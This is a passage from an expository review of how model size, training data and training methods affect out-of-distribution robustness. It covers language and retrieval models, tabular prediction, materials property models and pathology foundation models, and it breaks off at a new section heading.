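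Most of the fine-tuned models followed one trend, whatever their design, so a model's SQuAD score largely predicted its score elsewhere. Among fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, two families of language models, size did not correlate strongly with effective robustness. Two training methods designed to improve robustness did not raise models above the trend.

Models without fine-tuning did rise above it. Some answered without any SQuAD examples, and others had a few in the prompt (in-context learning). The best in-context model did about as well on the OOD datasets as the best fine-tuned model, although it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16, the models improved on SQuAD but lost effective robustness, as image models often do during fine-tuning.

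Some results suggested that model size mattered. After fine-tuning on a few examples, GPT models with more than a billion parameters kept more effective robustness than smaller models, but they also differed from the smaller models in design. On one dataset of quiz-show questions, most models without fine-tuning lost their robustness advantage, but GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT did not.

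These results suggested that models that need fewer examples to learn a task might be more robust, because they would have less chance to pick up the quirks of one dataset. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on 14 datasets covering sentiment analysis, question answering and natural language inference (deciding how two sentences are logically related). They compared models at equal ID accuracy, so they measured effective robustness.

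Larger BERT models needed fewer examples in sentiment analysis, language inference and question answering, but were more robust on average only in sentiment analysis. Pretraining on up to a billion tokens instead of 10 million also reduced the number of examples needed. It improved average robustness in sentiment analysis and language inference, but not in question answering. Writing the task as a natural-language prompt helped when there were few training examples, but the benefit disappeared after about 130 examples in sentiment analysis and 1,000 in language inference.

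In one case, larger models had lower effective robustness. The researchers trained models to judge the sentiment of single sentences and then tested them on whole film reviews. Larger models did better on the sentences but no better on the reviews. Needing fewer examples was therefore not generally linked to robustness, and the averages hid large differences between datasets.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, found a similar problem in newer models. They fine-tuned models from the OLMo2 and OPT families and tracked their performance on several OOD datasets. After they controlled for ID performance, better performance on one OOD dataset was associated with better performance on another in some models and worse performance in others. A gain on a single unfamiliar dataset is therefore weak evidence of general robustness.

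### Irrelevant text in the prompt

Users now often give a language model long documents, search results or earlier conversations along with a question. Much of this material may be irrelevant. Irrelevant text doesn't change the correct answer, but it makes the input different from the clean questions in most benchmarks.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added such distractors to 11 datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment (including social bias) and the use of software tools. Some distractors were random documents or chat histories, while others resembled the question but did not help answer it. The researchers checked that the distractors did not change or reveal the correct answer, and discarded 2.7% of the examples.

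To isolate the effect of size, they tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally lost less performance when the prompt contained distractors. Robustness improved most clearly between 4 and 8 billion parameters and was nearly identical at 14 and 32 billion.

Comparisons between model families are less controlled, but even strong models remained vulnerable. With distractors that resembled the question, the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 48.0. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b started lower, at 72.0, but fell only to 50.2. The largest relative drop, from 32.4 to 6.3, was in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

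That last drop of about 80% looks worse partly because Lee and colleagues averaged the scores with the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to very low scores, and this model scored only 0.8 on one of the tool-use tests. With an ordinary average, its score would have fallen from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of about 45%. That is still large, but much closer to the other models' drops.

Training for this specific problem also helped when it used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. With distractors that resembled the question, a reward based on the final answer raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples with distractors instead lowered the score from 24.6 to 16.7. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without this training scored 41.6, so the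 best training method closed about half the gap between the two models.

Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and compared them by length. When distractors were present, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark they examined. Longer reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a model that is already confused may write more. But the result does not support the idea that a model can overcome distractors just by using more computation to reason for longer.

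*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies a related setting, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt and the task then shifts in the worst possible way. Its theory, worked out for a simplified transformer, predicts diminishing returns from size. The largest shift the model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so tolerating a shift twice as large takes four times the capacity. Tests of 21 pretrained models broadly agreed with the theory, although very deep models gained less than it predicts.

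### Search models and the balance between size and data

Many search systems use dense retrieval, in which a network turns queries and documents into vectors and ranks documents by how well their vectors match the query's. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained such networks on web searches. They called performance on familiar kinds of search "effectiveness" and tested OOD robustness on 18 other datasets. The networks had about 0.5 million to 87 million parameters, and the training sets had 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages.

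Loss on both familiar and unfamiliar searches followed a power law. For N parameters and D training pairs, the combined formula is

loss = [ (M / N)^(μ/η) + D₀ / D ]^η + δ

where M, D₀, μ, η and δ are fitted constants, and δ is the loss that remains however large N and D become. With plentiful data, the part of the loss that scaling can remove is (M / N)^μ, so a larger μ means a greater benefit from size.

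Larger networks were more robust, but robustness improved much less with size than effectiveness did. The fitted μ was 0.38 for effectiveness and 0.10 for robustness, which in this fit combined unfamiliar searches with deliberate attacks. Making a network ten times larger would therefore cut the removable loss to 42% of its previous value on familiar searches and to 79% on the robustness tests.

More data had the opposite pattern in absolute terms. For a network with 82 million parameters, the formula implies that increasing the training set from 30,000 to 480,000 pairs lowers the loss by about 0.09 on the robustness tests and 0.06 on familiar searches. The proportional improvement is larger on familiar searches because the loss there started much lower.

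Liu and colleagues estimate that improving both robustness and effectiveness by 10% over a leading 7-billion-parameter model would take about 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. The estimate is very uncertain because they fitted the formula behind it to networks about 2,000 times smaller than that. They also found that continually adjusting the balance between ordinary and altered examples during training improved the combined results about as much as making the network or dataset several times larger.

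### Consistent answers and correct answers

A model's answer can also change when a user asks the same question in different words. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked every question in 24 ways, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, the amount of meaningless noise in the prompt and the randomness of the model's output. They measured robustness as the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer all 24 times.

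Average task performance explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure. On IMDB, an easy task of judging whether film reviews are positive, all the models scored 95% to 97% and answered 81% to 94% of the questions fully consistently. A model with 97% accuracy that made its errors at random would get all 24 versions of a question right only 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). The models' errors were therefore concentrated on certain questions, as one would expect if some reviews are harder to judge.

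Size may still affect consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by only about one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. But on a set of financial questions, Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same accuracy and the same consistency.

A model can be consistent without being accurate on OOD questions, because it can give the same wrong answer every time. On the financial questions, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 4%, the lowest of 14 models, but had the highest consistency score, 63%. That test used a different measure of consistency, based on how much a model's score on each question varied, but a model can also do well on this measure by being consistently wrong.

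The 24 versions of a question also came from the same dataset and kept the same meaning, so they did not test new subjects or kinds of problem. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, since it tends to improve as models master a task, but acknowledge that their results may not extend to deliberate attacks or changes in meaning. The distractor tests show that a model can do well on clean questions and still not be robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, but only 33% after Lee and colleagues added misleading documents that left the correct answers unchanged.

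## Table and materials predictions that worsened with more data

In most of the image and language experiments, extra training data either helped or made little difference. In some other tasks, more data increased errors on shifted data even as errors on familiar data kept falling. The clearest examples come from large tables of records and databases of materials.

### Eight tables with up to about ten million rows

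Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, collected eight real tasks in which a model predicts one column of a table from the others. They trained models on 10,000 rows, then repeatedly doubled the training set, up to around ten million rows. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and the test rows stayed the same, so only the amount of training data changed.

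In seven of the tasks, the test rows came from later dates than the training rows. In the flight-delay task, for example, models learned from flights in 2016–2022 and predicted which flights in 2024 would leave more than 15 minutes late. In the eighth task, models rated how relevant web documents were to a search, and the test rows came from different searches than the training rows. The researchers also held back some rows from the training period as an in-distribution (ID) test.

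The table shows how an ordinary neural network with a few layers performed on the shifted test rows. The first six tasks use root-mean-square error, where lower is better, and the last two use average precision, where higher is better. Average precision suits rare outcomes such as fraud.

| Task | 10,000 training rows | All training rows |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1.668 | 1.445 |
| Search relevance | 0.159 | 0.134 |
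| Map routing | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Delivery time | 0.559 | 0.545 |
| Cooking time | 0.488 | 0.479 |
| Market movements | 0.810 | 0.806 |
| Bank fraud (average precision) | 0.035 | 0.083 |
| Flight delay (average precision) | 0.331 | 0.367 |

More data helped in every task. The error fell by 16% on search relevance but by only 0.4% on market movements, where most methods stopped improving at about a million rows.

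A better training method could replace a great deal of data. TabPack trains 64 networks with different settings and combines the best ones. On the weather task, one version trained on 320,000 rows matched the error of the ordinary network trained on the full table, which has more than 30 times as many rows. On the full table, that version also took less time to tune and train than the ordinary network, 4.9 hours compared with 7.3.

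To study size, Rubachev and colleagues trained 1,100 networks for each task at each amount of data, 95,700 in total. The networks had 11 widths, from about 10,000 to 10 million parameters, with 100 combinations of two training settings at each width. On the ID tests, larger networks did better in almost every task, and the benefit grew with the amount of data. On the shifted tests, networks with about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best results in most tasks, and making them up to a hundred times larger gave little or no consistent gain.

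Both sets of results came from the same training runs, so the larger networks had learned patterns that improved predictions for the training period but were of little use later.

### Choosing a model with the wrong validation data

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which is data held back from training. They also use this set to decide when to stop training. Rubachev and colleagues compared validation rows from the same source as the training data with rows from later dates or, for the search task, from new searches. These shifted validation rows were separate from the test rows, so the researchers did not use the test answers to choose models.

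The choice of validation data made little difference to out-of-distribution (OOD) results with small training sets, but it began to matter at around a million rows. With in-distribution (ID) validation data, more training rows kept improving the network's ID results but eventually made its OOD results worse in several tasks, most clearly weather, flight delay and cooking time. With shifted validation data, OOD results generally kept improving or levelled off, sometimes at the expense of ID results. LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, was less sensitive to this choice. With ID validation data, it mostly gained less from extra rows or got slightly worse.

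A hypothetical case shows how validation data can have this effect. Suppose a small network has errors of 1.40 on the training period and 1.50 on later dates, while a large one has errors of 1.35 and 1.55. Validation on the training period selects the large network, and validation on later dates selects the small one. With much less training data, the large network would probably overfit and do worse than the small one on both periods, so either validation set would select the small one. This may be why the two choices differed only at larger training sizes.

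This result qualifies the claim that more data makes models less robust. The training rows were the same in both cases, and the harm depended on which settings and stopping point the researchers chose. For a shift over time, a developer can often avoid the harm with little effort by holding back the most recent labelled rows for validation. That doesn't help with a shift for which no labelled examples exist yet, and even the most recent rows may differ from those the model will be used on.

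### Shifted examples in a foundation model's context

Developers pretrain a tabular foundation model on many tables, often millions of artificial ones. A user then supplies labelled rows as context, and the model predicts the missing value in a new row without further training. Rubachev and colleagues tested several such models with 10,000 to 640,000 rows of context, and most did better under shift with more rows.

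On the cooking task, whether more data helped depended on the version of a model called Kumo. The small version's error fell steadily from 0.4855 with 10,000 rows to 0.4808 with 640,000. The large version's error fell from 0.4850 to 0.4825 with 80,000 rows, then rose to 0.4852. These differences are small, but larger than the variation between repeated runs. Model size may not be the only cause, because the large version also had more pretraining data.

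These models have no separate step for selecting a version with validation data, so users commonly add all their labelled rows to the context. To test this approach, the researchers made the shift stronger by using only part of the training data. For flight delays, they kept only flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic; for weather, a short period in late spring, with July as the test period; and for cooking times, the oldest quarter of the data. They gave the foundation model TabPFN v3.5 between 5,000 and 40,000 shifted validation rows as extra context, and used the same rows to select an ordinary network.

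The extra rows improved TabPFN's predictions considerably when there were few training rows, and adding more extra rows improved them further. But TabPFN's out-of-distribution results got worse in all three tasks as the number of old training rows grew. The ordinary network was generally more stable and improved with more training rows, whether it had 5,000 or 40,000 validation rows.

Dilution is a likely reason. If a context has 40,000 recent rows, they make up 80% of it when there are 10,000 old rows but only 10% when there are 360,000, and nothing in the context marks them as closer to the cases the model has to predict. When the recent rows serve as validation data instead, they alone determine which network the developer keeps, regardless of the number of old rows. The experiment covered only one foundation model and three tasks, so a different way of marking or weighting the recent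 rows might still work.

### How wrong labels can reverse the relation

Rubachev and colleagues liken their results to those of Sanyal and colleagues, who found that higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy when they combined wrong labels with irrelevant inputs, called nuisance features.

In their simulation, each example had one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, and 20% of the training labels were wrong. The useful feature cannot explain the wrong labels, so a classifier can fit them only by memorising them with nuisance features. A larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels, so the classifier spreads weight over more nuisance features. More data therefore raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, whereas it raised both when the labels were correct.

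A simplified example shows how the two accuracies can diverge. Suppose the useful feature is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the classifier gives it a weight of 1. Each nuisance feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1. After training on a small dataset, the classifier also has 10 nuisance weights of size 0.6, while after training on a large one it has 250 of size 0.1. The classifier adds up the weighted features and picks the class from the sign of the total.

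On ID data, the nuisance features add noise to the score, with variance 10 × 0.6² × 0.1 = 0.36 in the first case and 250 × 0.1² × 0.1 = 0.25 in the second. Accuracy is Φ(useful signal / standard deviation of the noise), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, so the accuracies are Φ(1/0.6) and Φ(1/0.5).

Suppose a shift moves every nuisance feature by 0.04 in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by 10 × 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.24 in the first case and by 250 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 1 in the second.

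| Classifier | ID accuracy (%) | Drop in score under the shift | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nuisance weights of 0.6 | 95 | 0.24 | 94 |
| 250 nuisance weights of 0.1 | 98 | 1.00 | 75 |

Random fluctuations in many small features partly cancel out, but a shift that moves them all in one direction adds up. The second classifier therefore does better on ID data and much worse under the shift. Under the shift, it classifies nearly all negative examples correctly but only half of the positive ones, because the shift cancels the useful signal in the positive class.

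The theorem generalises this. It considers a classifier with k nuisance weights, each between τ and M in size. The shift lowers the score by an average of γ per unit of nuisance weight, and the shift in each feature also varies randomly and independently, with a spread of at most σ. If no positive score is above C, and C is below kτγ, the chance that the shift makes a positive score negative is at least

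1 − exp( −k × (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) )

In the second row of the table, k is 250, τ and M are 0.1, and γ is 0.04, so kτγ = 1. With σ² = 0.001, the formula implies that a score of 0.8 turns negative at least 99.9% of the time.

The assumption about the direction of the shift is the weak point. The simulation computed the shift from the trained classifier's own weights, which makes it resemble a deliberate attack. The relation was reversed when the shift was within 45 degrees of the most harmful direction, and became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. In a space of 299 features, a random direction is usually within a few degrees of perpendicular to the most harmful one, so something other than chance would have to align a natural shift with the nuisance weights.

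A misleading cue could be such a reason, and experiments on real images support this. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world matched the label 90% of the time, and they mislabeled many of the training images. Among networks that fitted every training label, those with better ID accuracy had worse OOD accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were correct, even with the misleading cue, and it nearly disappeared when the labels were wrong but there was no misleading cue.

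Stopping training early, penalising large weights or using narrower networks could keep a network from fitting all the wrong labels. Among networks that did not fit them all, higher ID accuracy again correlated with higher OOD accuracy, though less strongly than with correct labels. But the researchers used an error probability of 50%, much higher than in most datasets people would choose to train on. Rubachev and colleagues also did not show that wrong labels caused predictions on their tables to worsen. Patterns that held in the training period and changed later could have the same effect.

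### Inverse relations without added label noise

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that accuracy on familiar and new data can move in opposite directions even when no labels have been made wrong. On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, they took ten networks that differed only in their random starting values and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with slightly higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one. Most of the difference between versions came from the number of passes.

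Training many versions of the last layer with a method that pushes each to rely on different features made the pattern much clearer. As in-distribution accuracy increased, out-of-distribution accuracy first rose, then fell.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line, because ID accuracy was almost the same for all of them while OOD accuracy varied widely. The plot no longer showed the inverse relation within each network. Studies that select every model by ID accuracy have a similar problem, because they discard models that have slightly lower ID accuracy but do better under the shift.

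In further experiments with standard training methods, Teney and colleagues found that ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related to some extent in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, stopping training based on ID accuracy produced a different model than stopping based on OOD accuracy, with a clear trade-off between the two accuracies.

They explain the trade-off with a linear model. Adding a misleading cue lowers the model's ID error because the cue predicts the answer in ID data. It raises the OOD error if the cue's relation to the answer changes enough under the shift.

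Teney and colleagues also argue that more data from the same source is unlikely to fix this, because the extra data would contain the same misleading pattern.

These results do not show that ID and OOD accuracy usually conflict. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often they do, and the two are closely and positively related on ImageNetV2 and many other tests.

### Materials with an element missing from the training data

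In materials science, researchers can create a distribution shift by removing every compound that contains a given element from the training data, then testing the model on those compounds. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) did this for most of the periodic table. It also left out whole rows and columns of the table and types of crystal, running more than 700 tests in total.

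The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, which helps show whether a material is stable. The data came from three databases of quantum-mechanical calculations, with about 76,000, 146,000 and 1 million materials. The measure of accuracy was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does only as well as always predicting the average, and negative for a model that does worse.

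Most of the tests were easy. In the Materials Project, the medium-sized database, a neural network called ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the missing elements. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so for 68%. The main failures were on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

Neither a large network nor a large training set was necessary for one shift that Li and colleagues tested. They took about 1,200 structures made only of the six neighbouring elements from chromium to copper, and left out one element at a time. XGBoost's R² on structures with the left-out element was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on in-distribution data.

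A model can predict the properties of compounds containing an element missing from its training data because its inputs describe elements by features such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. What it learns from nickel and iron can therefore apply to cobalt. A language model that read text descriptions of the crystals did worst on most of the missing elements, despite good in-distribution accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that it treated each element's name as a separate token, with no built-in information about which elements are similar.

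### Inside and outside the region the training data cover

Li and colleagues distinguish two meanings of out-of-distribution (OOD) to explain why some tests were easy and others were not. Test materials are statistically OOD if some attribute, such as the elements they contain, has a different distribution from the training data. They are representationally OOD if the numbers a model uses to describe them also fall outside the region that the training data cover.

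The researchers measured coverage by reducing those numbers to a two-dimensional map, on which similar materials lie close together. They estimated the density of training materials around each test material on the map, and counted the test material as covered if that density was above a fixed threshold.

| Materials left out of training | Share inside the covered region (%) |
|---|---|
| Compounds with an element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93 |
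| Compounds of five or more elements | 92 |
| Magnesium compounds | 76 |
| Oxygen compounds | 13 |
| Hydrogen compounds | 13 |

Accuracy also varied with coverage within one test. R² was above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds inside the covered region and close to 0 for those outside it.

Many supposed OOD tests therefore measure interpolation, or prediction between known examples. Almost all the test compounds with five or more elements lay close to simpler compounds in the training data, though earlier work had treated success on them as an ability that emerges with scale. Leaving out a type of crystal symmetry has the same weakness. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one with a different symmetry, so a training set with no cubic crystals can still contain nearly identical structures.

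The measure is imperfect. A two-dimensional map loses information, the threshold is a choice, and some materials in dense regions still had large errors. For neural networks, the map also depends on what the model has learned, so coverage is partly a property of the model.

### When more data raised the error

Li and colleagues trained ALIGNN on random samples of different sizes and found that the effect of more data depended on how well the training data covered the test materials. For compounds of five or more elements, errors fell steadily as the training set grew. For fluorine compounds, which were absent from training, errors were already large with 100 training materials and grew as the number rose to 100,000. For hydrogen compounds, errors fell at first and then rose. In-distribution errors fell throughout.

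In the largest database, the average error on hydrogen compounds became five times larger when the training set grew from about 10,000 to 1 million materials without hydrogen. The errors had centred on zero with the smaller training set, but most predictions were too high with the larger one. The network had apparently learned rules about other elements from the additional materials and applied them more consistently to hydrogen, for which they were wrong.

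Part of the harm may come from longer training. The researchers trained ALIGNN for 25 passes through the data, so a training set 100 times larger also led to about 100 times as many adjustments to the network. In separate experiments on compounds outside the covered region, longer training alone often raised the error. When the training data lacked fluorine, for instance, XGBoost's error fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose steadily.

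Li and colleagues also chose their training settings using ID validation data, which had caused trouble in the tabular tasks. Validating on a different element left out of training might have led to shorter training and less harm, but they did not test this. Their results are strong evidence that more data can worsen OOD errors under ordinary training settings, but weaker evidence that the data themselves were the cause.

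### A few relevant examples

Later work has looked at which additional data would help. *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks* (Zhao and Li, 2026) returns to six of the missing elements from the 2024 study, which Kangming Li led. Zhao and Li first removed every compound of an element, then added back a few.

Two compounds cut ALIGNN's errors on hydrogen and fluorine by more than 75%. With ten, the average error was below 0.2 electronvolts per atom for all six elements. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, ten compounds gave 85–95% of the improvement from a thousand. In the earlier study, by contrast, hundreds of thousands of compounds without hydrogen had made predictions for hydrogen worse.

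The 2024 study suggested that a linear correction could fix predictions that were consistently too high. Zhao and Li fitted one to the same ten compounds. It lowered the error on hydrogen from 1.62 to 0.59, but retraining the network with those compounds lowered it to 0.14, so the network must have learned more from them than a linear correction.

When the training data contained no compounds of an element, the error on that element depended heavily on how the inputs described the elements. Giving each element its own separate input, with no information about how similar the elements are, produced an error of 2.83 on oxygen. Removing all information about the elements, which left only the crystal's geometry, lowered the error to 0.92, and describing the elements by their chemical properties lowered it to 0.75. Separate inputs did worse than no element information because the network had never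 been trained on the input for the missing element. After Zhao and Li added ten compounds of that element, the choice of description made little difference.

Related elements can also supply useful data. Xiao and Tadano (2026), in *Materials representations organize transferable supervision for chemical extrapolation*, ranked elements by how useful their compounds should be for predicting a property of compounds containing an element missing from the training data. Without using measurements of that property, they found the direction in which a pretrained network's representation of a compound moves as the compound contains more of each element. They ranked elements higher if their directions were similar to the missing element's. For copper, the top six were silver, gold, nickel, mercury, cadmium and palladium.

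They then removed the compounds containing certain elements and trained on 10,000 of the remaining compounds, which kept the amount of data constant. Removing the six highest-ranked elements raised the error in formation energy by about 0.10–0.11 electronvolts per atom, while removing the elements ranked 11th to 16th changed it by less than 0.005. The ranking worked better than similarity in chemical properties or being in the same column of the periodic table, and it was also informative for a different property and for other databases. Researchers could therefore use it to decide which compounds to measure.

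Two other studies found that relevant data mattered more than the amount of data or the design of the model. *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) tested how well models predict the energy needed to split a crystal, and found that relevant training data could affect OOD accuracy ten times as much as the model's design. One sophisticated network trained only on catalyst data had an R² of −2.56, while models trained on a broad materials dataset had values above 0.88. In *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026), success on unseen materials followed the number of different materials in the database rather than the number of records. This study was much smaller, with four versions of one database and at most 13 test materials.

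Model design can still matter a great deal when the training data are the same. *UniHam* (2026) compared two networks that predict the quantum-mechanical description of a material's electrons. When whole groups of elements were left out of training, one network's errors were 6–8 times its ID error, while the other's were only 1.9–4.1 times. Both networks handled a shift in size almost perfectly, with training structures of at most 60 atoms and test structures of up to 444. The networks base their predictions on each atom's surroundings, so a larger structure is not very different from the training data if its atoms have similar surroundings.

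## Pathology models across hospitals

In the tumour-detection dataset Camelyon17, networks that did equally well on slides from the hospitals they were trained on varied widely on slides from a new one. Many pathology systems now build on foundation models, which are pretrained on thousands or millions of slides. These models differ greatly in size and training data, so comparing them is one way to test whether scale makes a network less dependent on which hospital a slide comes from.

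### How a model describes a slide

A laboratory cuts a biopsy into thin sections and stains them, usually with dyes that colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. A scanner then produces a very large digital image, which software splits into thousands of small tiles. The foundation model turns each tile into a feature vector, a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. Developers usually leave the foundation model unchanged and train a small classifier on these vectors to detect tumours, grade them or predict how a patient will respond to treatment.

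The foundation model is trained without diagnoses. A common method uses two networks, a student and a slowly changing copy of it called the teacher, which receive different crops of the same tile. The student is trained to match the teacher's output. A second objective trains it to match the teacher's output for parts of the tile that are hidden from the student.

Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *HERO* to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters at the company Caris Life Sciences. They selected 500 million tiles from about 575,000 slides, and training took about ten days on 32 GPUs. *Atlas 2* (2026) describes a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, trained on 5.5 million slides.

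This training uses no information about which features matter to a doctor. Laboratories cut tissue to different thicknesses, use different dyes and scan with different machines, all of which changes the image. Two crops of one tile have the same tint and sharpness, so a model can match them partly by the laboratory's effects on the image. Developers often alter the colours of the crops at random to discourage this, but some of these effects remain. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that simple classifiers could identify the hospital from a model's features with 88–98% accuracy.

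The traces are dangerous when they correlate with the diagnosis. If one hospital supplies mostly cancerous tissue and another mostly healthy tissue, a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital, just as a Waterbirds classifier can rely on the background. In one of BIFOLD's examples, a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because the tissue came from a hospital it had associated with healthy samples.

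### The robustness index

The robustness index measures whether a model's features group tissue more by biology or by hospital. For each tile, it looks at the k tiles with the most similar feature vectors, known as the nearest neighbours. Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has these ten neighbours:

| Neighbouring tiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 4 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 3 |
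| Normal, hospital A | 2 |
| Normal, hospital B | 1 |

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the index as a ratio:

index = neighbours of the same tissue or cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

In the example, seven neighbours are tumours and six come from hospital A, so the index is 7/6, or about 1.17. In practice, the researchers used 50 neighbours and added up the counts over all tiles before dividing.

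Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced a benchmark called PathoROB, which uses a different version of the index. It ignores neighbours that match the tile in both respects or in neither, because they could be close for either reason. With SO for neighbours of the same type from another hospital, and OS for neighbours of another type from the same hospital, the formula is

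index = SO / (SO + OS)

The example has three SO neighbours and two OS neighbours, so its PathoROB index is 3/5, or 0.6. The index runs from 0 to 1, while the ratio has no upper limit, so a PathoROB index of 0.8 is not worse than a ratio of 1.2. The four tumour tiles from hospital A count equally in both halves of the ratio, so for the same set of neighbours, the ratio is above 1 and the index is above 0.5 exactly when SO is larger than OS.

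Neither version measures accuracy at a new hospital. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested how well the PathoROB index predicts a related failure. They trained simple classifiers on the features of 20 models, making hospital and diagnosis increasingly correlated in the training data. Models with a higher index lost less accuracy as this correlation increased (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.92 on three datasets, when the test tiles came from hospitals in the training data).

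Grisi and colleagues also found a flaw in the index. On PathoROB's Camelyon dataset, which consists of lymph-node tissue, only 10–46% of the tiles affected a model's score. The remaining tiles had no SO or OS neighbours among the 11 nearest, so the index left them out, and it left out different tiles for different models. The researchers therefore proposed a measure that gives every tile a score:

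margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest SO tiles, however far away they are, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest OS tiles. If these distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is 0.2. A positive margin means tissue of the same type from other hospitals is closer than tissue of a different type from the same hospital.

The two measures ranked the models in almost the same order on Camelyon (correlation 0.95). The margin also shows how many tiles are at risk. Virchow2 had the highest median margin, yet 12.9% of its tiles had a margin of zero or below, compared with 99.3% for the worst model. On hospitals absent from the classifiers' training data, the median margin predicted the loss of accuracy less well, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.85. A good score is therefore useful evidence about robustness, but it does not replace testing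 at the new hospital.

### Do larger training sets raise the index?

de Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using a model's features could identify the medical centre with at least 93% accuracy for all ten models, but the cancer type with at most 83%.

Classification errors were also linked to the hospital a tile came from. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using a model called Phikon-v2 confused breast cancer with colon cancer, the closest neighbour of the wrong type came from the same hospital as the test tile in more than 95% of cases, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

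Newer versions of a model did not always do better. The original Phikon has 86 million parameters and was trained on about 40 million tiles. Phikon-v2 has 300 million parameters and was trained on 460 million tiles, but its ratio was lower (0.74 compared with 0.84). Virchow2 is the same size as Virchow and was trained on about twice as many slides (3.1 million compared with 1.5 million). Its ratio was higher (1.2 compared with 0.93), but its developers had also changed the training method and used more varied data.

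PathoROB made a broader comparison of 20 models across 28 types of tissue or cancer and 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that these models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that the correlation between training-data size and robustness was 0.692. BIFOLD reports that larger models with more diverse training data did best, along with models trained on both images and text reports.

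This is some of the strongest evidence in pathology that scale helps, but 20 models are a small sample. If they were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.36 to 0.87. The models also differ in many ways besides training set size.

Li and colleagues compared HERO's PathoROB index with those of six earlier models:

| Model | Training slides | Average index |
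|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.469 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.598 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.630 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.757 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1 million | 0.814 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.861 |
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.892 |

Among the six earlier models, those trained on more slides always had a higher index. HERO has a higher index than Virchow2 but was trained on less than a fifth as many slides. Li and colleagues sorted their tiles into 10,000 groups of similar appearance and limited how many came from each group, so that common tissue did not dominate training. They also varied the staining colours during training. Either choice, or something else about the model or its data, could explain HERO's higher index, and the comparison does not show which.

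### Why later studies found less benefit from scale

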